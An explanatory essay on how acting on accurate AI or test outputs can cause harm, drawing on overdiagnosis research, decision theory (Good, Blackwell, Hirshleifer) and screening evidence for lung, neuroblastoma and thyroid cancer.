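# Harms that arise from acting on accurate AI outputs rather than from AI errors

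## How a correct result can lead to harm

A correct result from an artificial intelligence (AI) system can lead to harm when someone acts on it and the action does damage. This differs from the more familiar harm caused by AI errors, such as a missed tumour or a false accusation. In medicine, patients were injured by the follow-up to accurate tests well before AI read any scans. The same can happen wherever an institution acts on what a system finds or predicts, and AI tools now look for cancers, search software for security flaws and predict how individual people will fare.

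An AI output, such as a finding, a diagnosis or a forecast, is accurate if it is correct when judged against an independent reference standard. The downstream response is whatever people and institutions do because of that output, such as another test, an operation, a software patch or an evacuation.

William Casarella, a radiologist at Emory University, had a virtual colonoscopy, which uses a CT scan to screen the colon for cancer. Casarella described the experience in the journal *Radiology*, and the physician Harriet Hall retold it for Science-Based Medicine. The colon was normal, but the scan also showed a lesion on a kidney, a 2 cm mass in the liver and several small growths, or nodules, at the base of both lungs. The kidney lesion turned out to be a benign cyst, and a needle biopsy of the liver found only dead tissue. A sharper CT scan confirmed the lung nodules, and a PET scan, which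 can detect active cancer, was negative. Surgeons nevertheless collapsed the right lung and cut three pieces out of it. The nodules came from histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, and needed no treatment. The bill was more than $50,000, and Casarella took narcotics for two weeks of severe pain, was disabled for four weeks, and had persistent chest pain because the operation had cut nerves between the ribs.

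Hall calls the case atypical, and it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. It does show that harm can occur without any mistake about the image, since the nodules were there. The case did not involve AI, but software that marked the same nodules would also have been correct, and the same operation could have followed.

### From output to outcome

In Casarella's case, an output (there are nodules in the lungs) led to a response (scans, a biopsy, surgery) and then an outcome (chronic pain, and no cancer prevented). What matters to the patient is the net effect, which is the harm the response prevents minus the harm it causes, compared with what would have happened without the output.

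The usual accuracy scores cover the output alone. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

A false positive is a report of something that is not there. The two fractions only compare the output with the reference standard, so they don't measure treatment or complications. A nodule detector would score the same whether every nodule led to an operation or none did.

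In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels for judging the value of an imaging test. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, applied a version of this scheme to 173 AI products on the European market. Level 1 is technical feasibility and level 2 is accuracy, including sensitivity and specificity. The higher levels cover whether the product changes the radiologist's diagnosis (3), the patient's treatment (4), the patient's health (5), and costs and benefits to society (6). Of the 421 papers their update added, 57% tested accuracy and 24% tested any of the higher levels. Their data stop in March 2023, and they note that large breast-screening trials have appeared since.

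The gap is wider for lung nodules. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) found 60 studies of 16 commercial products. Forty-two tested accuracy, one tested the effect on patient management, and none reported patients' health outcomes. Evaluations of language models are little better. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) examined the 789 of 4,609 clinical evaluations that nominally dealt with treatment, and judged that only 180 were potentially reusable benchmarks focused on treatment itself. It compares this with clinical trials before the 1990s, when researchers often measured blood chemistry instead of survival.

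Part of the reason is that outcomes can take longer to measure than accuracy. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on AI metrics, makes patient and hospital outcomes the primary measures in prospective trials, with accuracy scores as a complement. But it notes that some of those outcomes take years to collect, whereas an accuracy study can use scans that a hospital already has.

### What a correct output is correct about

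An AI output that reports a 6 mm nodule in the right lung can be correct whether the nodule is cancer or a scar from an old infection. Even a correct cancer diagnosis leaves open whether the cancer would ever make the patient ill and, if it would, whether removing it would help.

*Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Fleischner Society, an international body that writes guidelines for chest imaging, sets its threshold for following up lung nodules at 6 mm because the estimated risk of cancer reaches about 1% at that size. At that risk, about 99 of every 100 correctly reported nodules are not cancer. Finding a smaller nodule reveals hardly anything about a person's risk of cancer. *Solid Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Less Than or Equal to 250 mm3* cites a large screening trial in which people with nodules under 100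 mm³, or about 6 mm across, had a two-year lung cancer risk of 0.6%, not significantly different from that of people with no nodules.

Commercial software produces many findings that are correct but have no medical use. Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues ran three AI tools on 740 routine hospital scans and had a radiologist sort what they marked (*Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, 2026). One tool made 1,336 detections. The radiologist classed 303 as wrong (such as blood vessels or bits of rib), 662 as real but clearly benign, and 375 as needing attention, though these published counts add up to four too many. So about half of this tool's detections were real nodules that needed no attention. The paper's abstract hides this distinction by counting the benign nodules and the errors together as 965 "wrong findings". Most of these patients already had a cancer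 diagnosis, so the proportions may not carry over to healthy people.

A correct finding is either consequential, meaning it would have caused harm if left alone, or harmless, meaning it never would have. Diagnosing a harmless disease, one that would never have caused symptoms or death, is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false positive because the patient does have the disease. Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025), in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, report that people often confuse the two and that researchers still disagree about exactly what overdiagnosis covers. Some would also count any diagnosis that turns out to be useless or to do more harm than good.

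Piessens and colleagues stress that an overdiagnosed condition looks the same at diagnosis as one that will later make the patient ill, and that the excess shows up only in population figures. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, calls this the core of the problem. Casarella's nodules were unusual because a laboratory could settle the matter afterwards. If they had been a very slow cancer, the operation would have removed the only evidence of how they would have developed. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) points out that ordinary test evaluations usually assess whether a disease is present, not whether it has reached a stage that matters, so they do not help here.

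Casarella's nodules were also incidental findings, or "incidentalomas", which are abnormalities found by chance in a test done for another reason. Such findings can still be harmful. *'Incidental thyroid cancer' is not synonymous with 'overdiagnosis'* (Tsybrovskyy, Sobrinho-Simões and Tallini, 2024) discusses a study of 122 thyroid cancers that doctors had found by chance, of which 36% were larger than 2 cm.

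Casarella's scan set off a cascade, a chain of tests and interventions in which each step prompts the next. According to AuntMinnie's *Following up incidental findings may do more harm than good*, the radiologist Lincoln Berland used the phrase "medical cascading syndrome" at a 2002 conference to describe what happened to a physician. That physician's story is so close to Casarella's that it may be the same one. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, most of 991 American internists reported cascades that had led to nothing clinically important but had still harmed patients. The survey relied on doctors' memories and does not show how often an incidental finding leads to such a cascade.

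A correct output can lead to too little action. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) makes this point about diagnostic models that report only the most likely label. Suppose a lesion has an 80% chance of being benign and a 20% chance of being a fast-growing cancer. "Benign" is the right label, and usually true, but a doctor who sees only that word may send the patient home.

### Four routes to harm

In the simplest case, an accurate output leads to harm by detecting a condition that would never have hurt the patient. Treatment then carries risks and cannot help. Even without treatment, Piessens and colleagues note, the diagnosis can bring fear, stigma and trouble with insurance, and monitoring has its own discomforts and often leads to treatment anyway. *Mycobacterium avium complex lung infection mimics lung cancer nodules*, a 2026 case series, cites a US national figure that 35% of surgically removed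 lung nodules were benign, most of them infections. Some of those infections may have needed drugs, so not all the findings were harmless, but few can have needed surgery.

In other cases, the response to a real problem does more harm than the problem itself. *Local Anesthetic Systemic Toxicity Complicating Thyroid Biopsy* describes what may be an extreme example, a 66-year-old man with metastatic melanoma and inoperable pancreatic cancer who went into intensive care after doctors attempted to biopsy a suspicious thyroid nodule. Given his other two cancers, it is hard to see how a third diagnosis could have helped him. Routine procedures carry risks too. A 2026 case series reports rates of 26% for collapsed lung and 0.12% for death after CT-guided needle biopsy. At those rates, biopsying 1,000 lung nodules that each had a 1% chance of being cancer would sample about 10 cancers, collapse about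 260 lungs and kill about one person. The Fleischner Society advises a repeat scan rather than a biopsy for single solid lung nodules of 6 to 8 mm.

A forecast can also cause harm by changing the outcome. For example, hospital software might predict that a patient with a brain injury will not survive. The doctors withdraw life support, partly because of the prediction, and the patient dies. This is called a self-fulfilling prediction because it helps bring about the outcome it forecasts through the decisions people base on it. Such predictions are hard to evaluate because the death is recorded as a correct forecast and raises the software's accuracy score.

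Finally, an institution may receive more correct findings than it can handle. Each may deserve a response, but the backlog leads to hurried work, missed follow-up, and delays for people with more urgent needs. *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department* reports that 72% of patients with a possible tumour found by chance went straight home from the emergency department, and that most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. Radiology was under strain before AI added to the findings. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* cites a study in which the number of images per full-time radiologist rose by 399% between 2009 and 2022. Software maintainers face a similar problem when they receive more genuine flaw reports than they can patch with care.

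These routes can combine. Acting on a harmless finding does more damage when the response is drastic, and a large number of findings leaves less time to work out which ones are harmless.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how acting on accurate results can do more harm than good. A detector identifies growths above a certain size without error. It finds them in 100 patients, of whom 10 have dangerous growths and 90 have harmless ones. Doctors treat all of them. Treatment does not always work, so it prevents 5 harms, but it causes serious complications in 8 patients. The net effect is 3 more harms than if no one had been treated.

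The hospital then buys a more sensitive detector, which finds smaller growths and also makes no errors. It finds 200 growths, 12 of them consequential. Treating all 200 patients prevents 6 harms but causes 16. If doctors treat only 30 of them and still prevent 5 harms, they cause about 2.4, so treatment prevents more harm than it causes.

| | Correct findings | Consequential | Treated | Harms averted | Harms caused | Net effect |
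|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, treat all | 100 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| More sensitive detector, treat all | 200 | 12 | 200 | 6 | 16 | −10 |
| More sensitive detector, treat 30 | 200 | 12 | 30 | 5 | 2.4 | +2.6 |

The extra 100 findings contain only 2 consequential ones. Treating them averts 1 more harm and causes 8 more.

This comparison depends partly on the assumption that a complication is as bad as the harm that treatment averts. The balance changes if each averted harm is a death and each complication an infection. If an averted harm counts *w* times as much as a complication, the first detector does net good once *w* exceeds 1.6 (because 5*w* must exceed 8). The more sensitive detector, with everyone treated, does more net good than the first only when *w* exceeds 8. Someone who thinks a life is worth more than eight infections could therefore reasonably prefer to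 treat everybody.

The other assumption is that doctors can pick the right 30 patients. If they chose at random, they would expect to avert 0.9 harms and cause 2.4, again a net harm. The improvement depends on knowing which growths are dangerous, and a detector that only reports growths does not provide that information. Real detectors also make errors. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that specificity in breast screening often falls as sensitivity rises, so a more sensitive tool may add false positives to the harmless findings.

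*A Just Standard*, an article on the ethics of brain imaging research, describes a similar comparison in the UK Biobank, a large health research project. Researchers checked the scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers in two ways. When a radiologist reviewed every scan, 179 people had incidental findings, and 21 of them eventually received a serious diagnosis. When radiographers, who operate the scanners, flagged only worrying scans for a radiologist to check, 18 people had findings and 5 received a serious diagnosis. The fuller review gave 161 more people a finding and led to 16 more serious diagnoses, or about ten extra findings for each extra serious diagnosis. The article calls the non-serious cases false positives, though in many of them the radiologist may have seen something real. Nearly everyone with a finding went for a clinical assessment. Many reported effects on their emotional well-being,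 finances or work, and most of those people had a diagnosis that was not serious. It is unclear whether the 16 people benefited from being diagnosed earlier, so the net effect is unknown.

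## The view that more accurate information should help

A person who learns something true can still do whatever they would have done without knowing it, and may now see a better option. After the scan, Casarella's surgeons could still have left the lungs alone, as they would have without it. On this view, accurate information is at worst useless, and if harm follows, something else went wrong. The statistician I. J. Good published a precise form of this argument in 1967.

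### Good's theorem

Good's "On the Principle of Total Evidence" addresses the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

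The answer uses expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible results, with each result weighted by how likely the decider thinks it is. Suppose the world may be in one of several states H₁, H₂ and so on, and that act *j* has utility uᵢⱼ if the state is Hᵢ. Before choosing, the decider can make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Good proved that

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

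The right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing the best act without looking. The left-hand side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result.

The proof starts from the fact that the probability of each state now is the average of its probabilities after each possible result. The right-hand side is therefore also an average over the results, but it uses the same act for all of them, while the left-hand side uses the best act for each. Choosing separately cannot do worse, because the decider could still choose the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each of its states the regime that suits it best. The two sides are equal only if a single act would be best whatever the result.

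In an invented example, a thousand patients each have a growth, which is dangerous in 100 of them and harmless in 900. Leaving a dangerous growth alone does 100 points of harm, and operating on it does 20. Leaving a harmless growth alone does no harm, and operating on it does 10 points. A free test flags 90% of the dangerous growths and 20% of the harmless ones.

| Patients | Number | Dangerous growths | Total harm if all have surgery | Total harm if none do |
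|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the test | 1,000 | 100 | 11,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the test | 270 | 90 | 3,600 | 9,000 |
| Cleared by the test | 730 | 10 | 7,400 | 1,000 |

Without the test, the best policy is to operate on no one, for a total loss of 10,000 points. With the test, doctors operate only on the flagged patients, for a total loss of 3,600 + 1,000 = 4,600 points. If the test were no better than a coin toss, the growths would be dangerous in 10% of each group. The best policy would still be to operate on no one, and the test would do no harm.

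The theorem is about averages, as Ahmed and Salow stress, so some people can still end up worse off. In the example, 180 patients with harmless growths have an operation they would have avoided without the test. These patients are harmed, and any of them could tell a story like Casarella's. But the policy is still much better overall than not testing, so such stories cannot refute Good, which would take a case where the information made the overall outcome worse.

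### Comparing one test with another

Good compared looking at information with not looking at it. The mathematician David Blackwell asked more generally when one source of information is better than another. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a demanding definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if it lets the decision-maker do at least as well in every possible decision problem.

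This holds exactly when someone could reproduce the second experiment by adding random noise to the first. For example, a sharp scan is more informative than a blurred copy of it. Blackwell proved the equivalence for two states in 1951, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) covered the general case. With two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and missed cases.

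Many pairs of tests, including detectors, cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose an older tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a newer one has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. For the thousand patients above, the best use of the older tool leads to 4,500 points of harm and the best use of the newer one to 5,100. If a missed dangerous growth does 200 points of harm instead of 100, the older tool leads to more harm than the newer one, at 6,500 points against 5,600. A more sensitive tool is therefore not necessarily more informative, and Blackwell's result does not guarantee that patients will gain when a hospital swaps one of these tools for the other. The guarantee does apply to a tool that improves on one kind of error and is no worse on the other.

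### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof is valid, so if accurate information leads to a net loss, one of its premises must have failed. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Ahmed and Salow set out several that Good left in the background. For the harms at issue here, five matter:

- The information costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- The decider chooses the best act in the light of it.
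- Doing nothing is still an available choice, as are all the other acts that were open before.
- Nobody else changes their behaviour because of the information.
- Getting or announcing the information does not change the outcome in question.

Accurate findings can lead to harm when doctors treat harmless conditions. If a scan finds all thousand growths in the example and surgeons remove every one without further testing, the total harm is 11,000 points, compared with 10,000 if nobody had looked. The patients are worse off only because the surgeons did not make the best choice, which was to leave the growths alone. Operating on a growth that turns out to be harmless can still be the right decision. The 180 flagged patients had a one-in-three chance of a dangerous growth, and operating was right given what the doctors knew. The fear that a diagnosis can bring also violates the first premise,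 because the information itself causes that harm.

When the response does more damage than the problem, the person deciding has again made the wrong choice, or could not make the right one. Ignoring the nodule was probably the best choice for the cancer patient whose attempted thyroid biopsy put him in intensive care. A doctor may know this and still feel unable to ignore a nodule once it is in the notes. In that case the information has removed an option, and the argument that an informed person can always act as if uninformed no longer holds.

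Self-fulfilling predictions violate the last premise. Skyrms illustrates the problem with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott keeps asking whether it is still dry, Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. His answer was accurate, but the test had used up the match. Similarly, a forecast that a patient will die can help cause the death if it leads doctors to withdraw life support. Researchers have since proved that a prediction model can stay accurate while the decisions based on it harm patients.

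Good's proof assumes that an observation takes negligible resources to obtain and use. That assumption fails when a team that can deal with a hundred reports receives ten thousand, even if every report is correct.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which a free and accurate observation leads to a losing bet. A clock has one hand and no marks, and the hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance shows its position only to within one step either side. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so a bet on "even" looks good, but it loses. If the hand points at an even number, a bet on "odd" looks good and also loses. If each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar when it wins, a person who looks and then takes the bet that seems better loses 60 cents every time, while a person who declines both bets without looking loses nothing.

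The trick works only if the viewer can't tell exactly which three positions the glance has left open, since otherwise they could work out the middle one. Good assumed that the possible results of an observation never overlap, but here they do. Whether human perception works like this is disputed, and I would not expect many medical findings to have this structure. Ahmed and Salow advise making the act depend on the true answer to a question, and looking first only when looking achieves that.

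### When everybody learns the same thing

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that an accurate public forecast can leave everyone worse off, even if it is free and everyone responds sensibly, because once people know who will suffer a loss, others will no longer agree to insure them against it.

For example, suppose two farmers have fields on opposite banks of a river. Each year one field floods and yields nothing, and the other yields 100 sacks of corn. Each field is equally likely to flood. Both farmers dislike risk, so let the utility of a harvest be the square root of the number of sacks. Without insurance, each farmer has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. If they agree in advance to split the harvest equally, each gets 50 sacks for certain, with a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

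Suppose that a perfect forecaster announces which field will flood before the farmers sign the deal. The farmer whose field will stay dry no longer has a reason to share, so the deal collapses and that farmer ends up better off. The total harvest is still 100 sacks, but each farmer's expected utility, judged before the announcement, has fallen from 7.07 to 5. Each would give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to prevent the announcement, because a guaranteed 25 sacks also has a utility of 5.

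Hirshleifer qualified his argument in two ways that defenders of information can use. First, the forecast does no harm if the farmers sign their insurance agreement before it arrives. Second, the loss depends on the forecast being useless for production. If a warned farmer could save more than about 17 sacks from the flood, both farmers would prefer to have the forecast, even without insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a later economic model, shows public information helping people protect themselves but making it harder for them to share risks. Which effect is larger depends on the conditions.

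Game theorists have found similar cases outside insurance. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which extra information helps every player, helps only one, or hurts them all. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that the usual examples compare two different games. Neyman shows that when the comparison is made within one larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed cannot be worse off at equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This result supports much of the original view, but it doesn't apply to the farmers, because they both received the forecast.

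### Ignorance also kills

If accurate information does net harm only when a premise fails, it makes sense to restore the premise and keep the information. Doctors can repeat a scan before they operate, and farmers can sign their contract before the forecast comes out. Withholding information also harms people, although they are harder to identify than a patient harmed by surgery.

Lung cancer screening is a good test of this argument because the scans find many nodules that are not cancer. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (2011) reports the results of the National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled 53,454 Americans, nearly all aged 55 to 74. They had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 30 years, and either still smoked or had quit within the previous 15 years. Researchers randomly assigned them to three yearly screenings with either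 low-dose CT or chest X-ray. Earlier trials had found that X-ray screening did not reduce lung cancer deaths.

After a median of 6.5 years, the CT group had 247 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 person-years and the X-ray group had 309, a reduction of 20% (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 26.7%). Deaths from all causes were 6.7% lower. In absolute terms, NEJM Clinician puts the risk of dying of lung cancer at 1.33% with CT and 1.66% with X-rays, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 people.

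CT found cancers earlier. According to STS's *NLST Findings*, 50% of the cancers in the CT group were at stage I, the earliest stage, compared with 31.1% in the X-ray group. That alone would prove little, since some of the extra early cancers might have been harmless. The 20% reduction in lung cancer deaths is much stronger evidence. It also accounts for patients who died from the investigation or treatment of lung cancer, since the researchers counted those as lung cancer deaths.

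The screening had considerable drawbacks. Over the three rounds, 39.1% of the CT group had at least one positive result, and 96.4% of positive results did not lead to a lung cancer diagnosis. These were classed as false positives, but a scan counted as positive if it showed an uncalcified nodule of 4 mm or more, so many were presumably correct reports of nodules that were not cancer. At least one complication followed 1.4% of positive CT results. Major complications occurred after an invasive procedure in 0.06% of the positive results that were not cancer and 11.2% of those that were.

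The 0.06% figure is low because of how doctors responded. More than 90% of positive results in the first round led to some follow-up, but this was usually more imaging, and invasive procedures were infrequent. The trial's radiologists wrote guidelines but did not require any particular response, so doctors could do little more than wait and look again if they chose. If they had sent everyone with a nodule for a biopsy or surgery, the same scans could have produced a very different result.

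Some of the cancers may have been harmless. The CT group had 1,060 lung cancers and the X-ray group 941, a difference that reflects both earlier diagnosis and overdiagnosis. *Screening for lung cancer*, a systematic review, pooled three other trials that compared CT with no screening and followed people for at least six years afterwards. It estimated an overdiagnosis rate of 7%, with a confidence interval from −10% to 24%, which includes the possibility of no overdiagnosis.

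Later evidence supports the reduction in deaths. NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian trial that judged nodules by volume and growth, found 24% fewer lung cancer deaths after 10 years, according to *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*. The review also reports that the American trial prevented, over about 12 years of follow-up, one lung cancer death for every 303 people screened. *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial*, a 2026 analysis, reweighted the trial's data to resemble the Americans now eligible for screening. It found a similar and perhaps slightly larger benefit, along with more false positives.

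Yet when Croatia was designing its national programme, only about 4% of eligible Americans had been screened. One explanation, given in *Design of the first national lung cancer screening program*, is that patients were anxious about the biopsies, scans and surgery that might follow. This fear can keep people from a test that would, on average, help them. At one death prevented per 303 people screened, about 330 of every 100,000 eligible people who stay away would die of lung cancer when screening could have saved them.

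## The view that some accurate findings are better not made

Lung screening saves lives because some of the cancers it finds are dangerous and doctors can still remove them. Some other tests mostly find disease that would never have caused harm. If doctors treat nearly everyone diagnosed with it, patients may on average be worse off than if they had not been tested. Researchers on overdiagnosis have made this argument since the early 1990s, most prominently William Black, a radiologist, and H. Gilbert Welch, a physician, both then at Dartmouth.

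Welch and Black (2010), in *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, argue that doctors cannot tell at diagnosis which cancers are harmless, so they tend to treat them all. Good's theorem suggests that an informed doctor could leave a harmless disease alone, but this requires knowing which diseases are harmless. The radiologist Matthew Davenport (2026), in *Why More Medical Testing Doesn’t Always Make Us Healthier*, says "It's terrifically hard to unsee something," making a similar point about small thyroid and kidney masses.

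These researchers don't reject screening in general. Welch and Black found little sign of overdiagnosed cancers from cervical or colorectal screening, since diagnoses of both cancers have fallen. They also accept that screening can be beneficial even when it leads to overdiagnosis. In a large European trial, a blood test for prostate cancer cut deaths from the disease by 20%, although perhaps 60% of the cancers it detected were overdiagnosed.

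### How a more sensitive test can mislead doctors

CT, MRI and ultrasound can show abnormalities long before a patient has symptoms. *Advances in Diagnostic Imaging and Overestimations of Disease Prevalence* (Black and Welch, 1993) warned that this could confuse doctors and ultimately harm patients. According to Dartmouth Medicine's *Hunting too hard*, the paper argued that better imaging distorts doctors' sense of how common a disease is and makes treatment look more effective than it is.

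A disease seems to become more common when a test can detect milder cases. The possible size of this apparent increase depends on how much disease is undetected, which autopsies can help estimate. Welch and Black cite a Finnish study of 101 autopsies in which pathologists examined slices of the thyroid gland taken every 2.5 mm. They found papillary cancer, the most common type, in 36% of the adults, and estimated that thinner slices would have revealed it in nearly everyone. Yet the lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or of having it spread to distant organs, is about 0.1%, so if a scanner correctly detected every thyroid cancer, almost none of them would matter.

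Treatment then seems to work better because many of the extra patients were never going to die of the disease. In a hypothetical example from the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, 400 of 1,000 patients who have symptoms of a cancer are alive five years after diagnosis, a survival rate of 40%. A screening test then adds 2,000 people whose cancers would never have progressed. All of them survive, so the rate rises to 2,400 out of 3,000, or 80%, but the same 600 people have died.

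Survival rates can mislead even when every cancer is dangerous. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the patient dies at the same age. This is called lead-time bias. In the Institute's example, a man with a cough learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies at 70. If a scan had found the cancer at 60 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70. Screening would therefore raise five-year survival for patients like him from 0% to 100%.

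Length bias arises because slow-growing cancers spend longer in the stage when a test can detect them before they cause symptoms. Suppose that each year 100 people develop a fast cancer, which causes symptoms after six months, and 100 develop a slow one, which causes symptoms after four years. On any day, 50 people have a fast cancer without symptoms and 400 have a slow one. If everybody has a scan that day, 89% of the cancers it finds are slow, although only half of all new cancers are. If fast cancers kill 80% of patients and slow ones kill 20%, then 27% of the patients found by the scan will die of their cancer, compared with 50% of cancer patients overall. This difference makes the scan look as if it saves lives, even if early treatment does nothing.

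Many doctors do not allow for these biases. The Institute describes a survey of 412 primary care doctors in which 76% wrongly believed that better five-year survival proves that a screening test saves lives, and about half thought that finding more cancers proves it. Patients can be misled too. Black told Dartmouth Medicine that an overdiagnosed person "will think they've been cured". Welch and Black describe a feedback loop in which the more overdiagnosis a test causes, the more grateful survivors it produces and the more popular it becomes.

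Researchers can avoid these biases by comparing deaths in two whole populations, only one of which had the test, instead of comparing survival among patients.

### Neuroblastoma in infants

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer that usually releases chemicals that can be detected in urine. Doctors in Kyoto began testing babies for it in 1973, and Japan extended the test to six-month-olds nationwide in the mid-1980s. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, reports that in the early results, survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2%. But some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment, and detecting these could have raised the survival rate even if the test saved no one.

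In 2002 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two studies that compared death rates. In the first, Quebec offered the test at three weeks and six months to all babies born there over five years, nearly half a million, and researchers used unscreened parts of North America as controls. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that doctors in Quebec diagnosed 118 cases, compared with an expected 54.5. Advanced disease did not become rarer. By the age of nine, 4.8 children per 100,000 had died of neuroblastoma in Quebec, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 in the control populations.

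The German researchers tested children later, at about one year, hoping to catch more of the dangerous tumours. They offered the test to 2.58 million children in six states and used 2.12 million in the rest of the country as controls (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002, *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age*). The test detected neuroblastoma in 149 of the 1.48 million children who took it, and 3 of the 149 died. Another 55 children tested negative but were diagnosed later, and 14 of them died.

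The death rate was therefore 2% among the children whose tumours the test found and 25% among those whose tumours it missed. But the screened children as a group died of neuroblastoma at about the same rate as children in the control states, 1.3 per 100,000 compared with 1.2. The proportion with stage 4 disease, which has spread widely, was also nearly the same. The researchers estimated that screening had overdiagnosed 7 children per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 9.2), which would be about 100 of the 149. After at least ten years of follow-up, mortality was 3.5 per 100,000 births in the screening states and 3.8 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

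Woods attributes the failure to the biology of the disease. Most tumours the test found would have regressed or responded to mild treatment anyway. The dangerous ones often did not release the chemicals, grew too fast for a single test to catch, or resisted treatment even when small. The overdiagnosed children had operations and drugs they did not need, and the National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* lists deaths from treatment complications among the harms.

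Neither study randomised the children, so the regions could have differed in some other way. Japanese comparisons also gave conflicting results. One found 72% lower neuroblastoma mortality among babies who took the test than among those who did not, but only about 10% of babies missed the test, and Katanoda notes that they may have been at higher risk of dying from any cause. After Japan stopped the programme in 2003, diagnoses in babies under one fell sharply but mortality hardly changed, in data up to 2014. Since the Canadian, German and later Japanese data agree, it is hard to believe that the test was saving many children.

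### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but ultrasound was cheap and widely available, and many healthy people had their necks scanned. In 2014, Ahn, Kim and Welch reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times that in 1993, while mortality from the disease had remained stable. Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016) describes a later study that attributed the rise mainly to the detection of small tumours, most likely through screening.

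Most of these patients had surgery. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 people diagnosed between 2005 and 2018, of whom 66% had the whole thyroid removed and another 24% had part of it removed. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes Ahn and colleagues' finding that among more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid cancer surgery, 11% had hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that upsets the body's calcium balance, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. At those rates, about 43,000 of the people who had surgery in the larger group would have had hypoparathyroidism, and about 8,000 a paralysed vocal cord.

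Welch, Kramer and Black (2019), in *Epidemiologic Signatures in Cancer*, regard a rise in diagnoses with flat mortality as a sign of overdiagnosis. They think it would be too great a coincidence for thyroid cancer to have become more common while treatment improved at exactly the same pace. They allow that small changes in the number of cancers that have already spread at diagnosis might reflect a real increase, though better scans are the more likely reason. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that in well-resourced regions overdiagnosis accounts for almost half of thyroid cancers in men and more than 80% in women.

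Later events in Korea support the overdiagnosis explanation. Screening declined as public concern about overdiagnosis grew. *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies* (Jung, Park and Kang, 2025) gives registry figures showing that new cases fell from 44,798 in 2012 to 25,576 in 2015. There were 376 deaths from thyroid cancer in 2012 and 372 in 2018, and the age-standardised death rate in the whole population fell from 1.06 to 0.80 per 100,000.

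Kim and colleagues worry that doctors may now be overlooking dangerous tumours. They calculated death rates among patients instead of the whole population, and found that thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 a year among those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Jung and colleagues reply that the rate was bound to rise once fewer harmless cancers were being diagnosed. They add that the patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed only briefly, which inflates the rate because the risk of death is highest in the first year.

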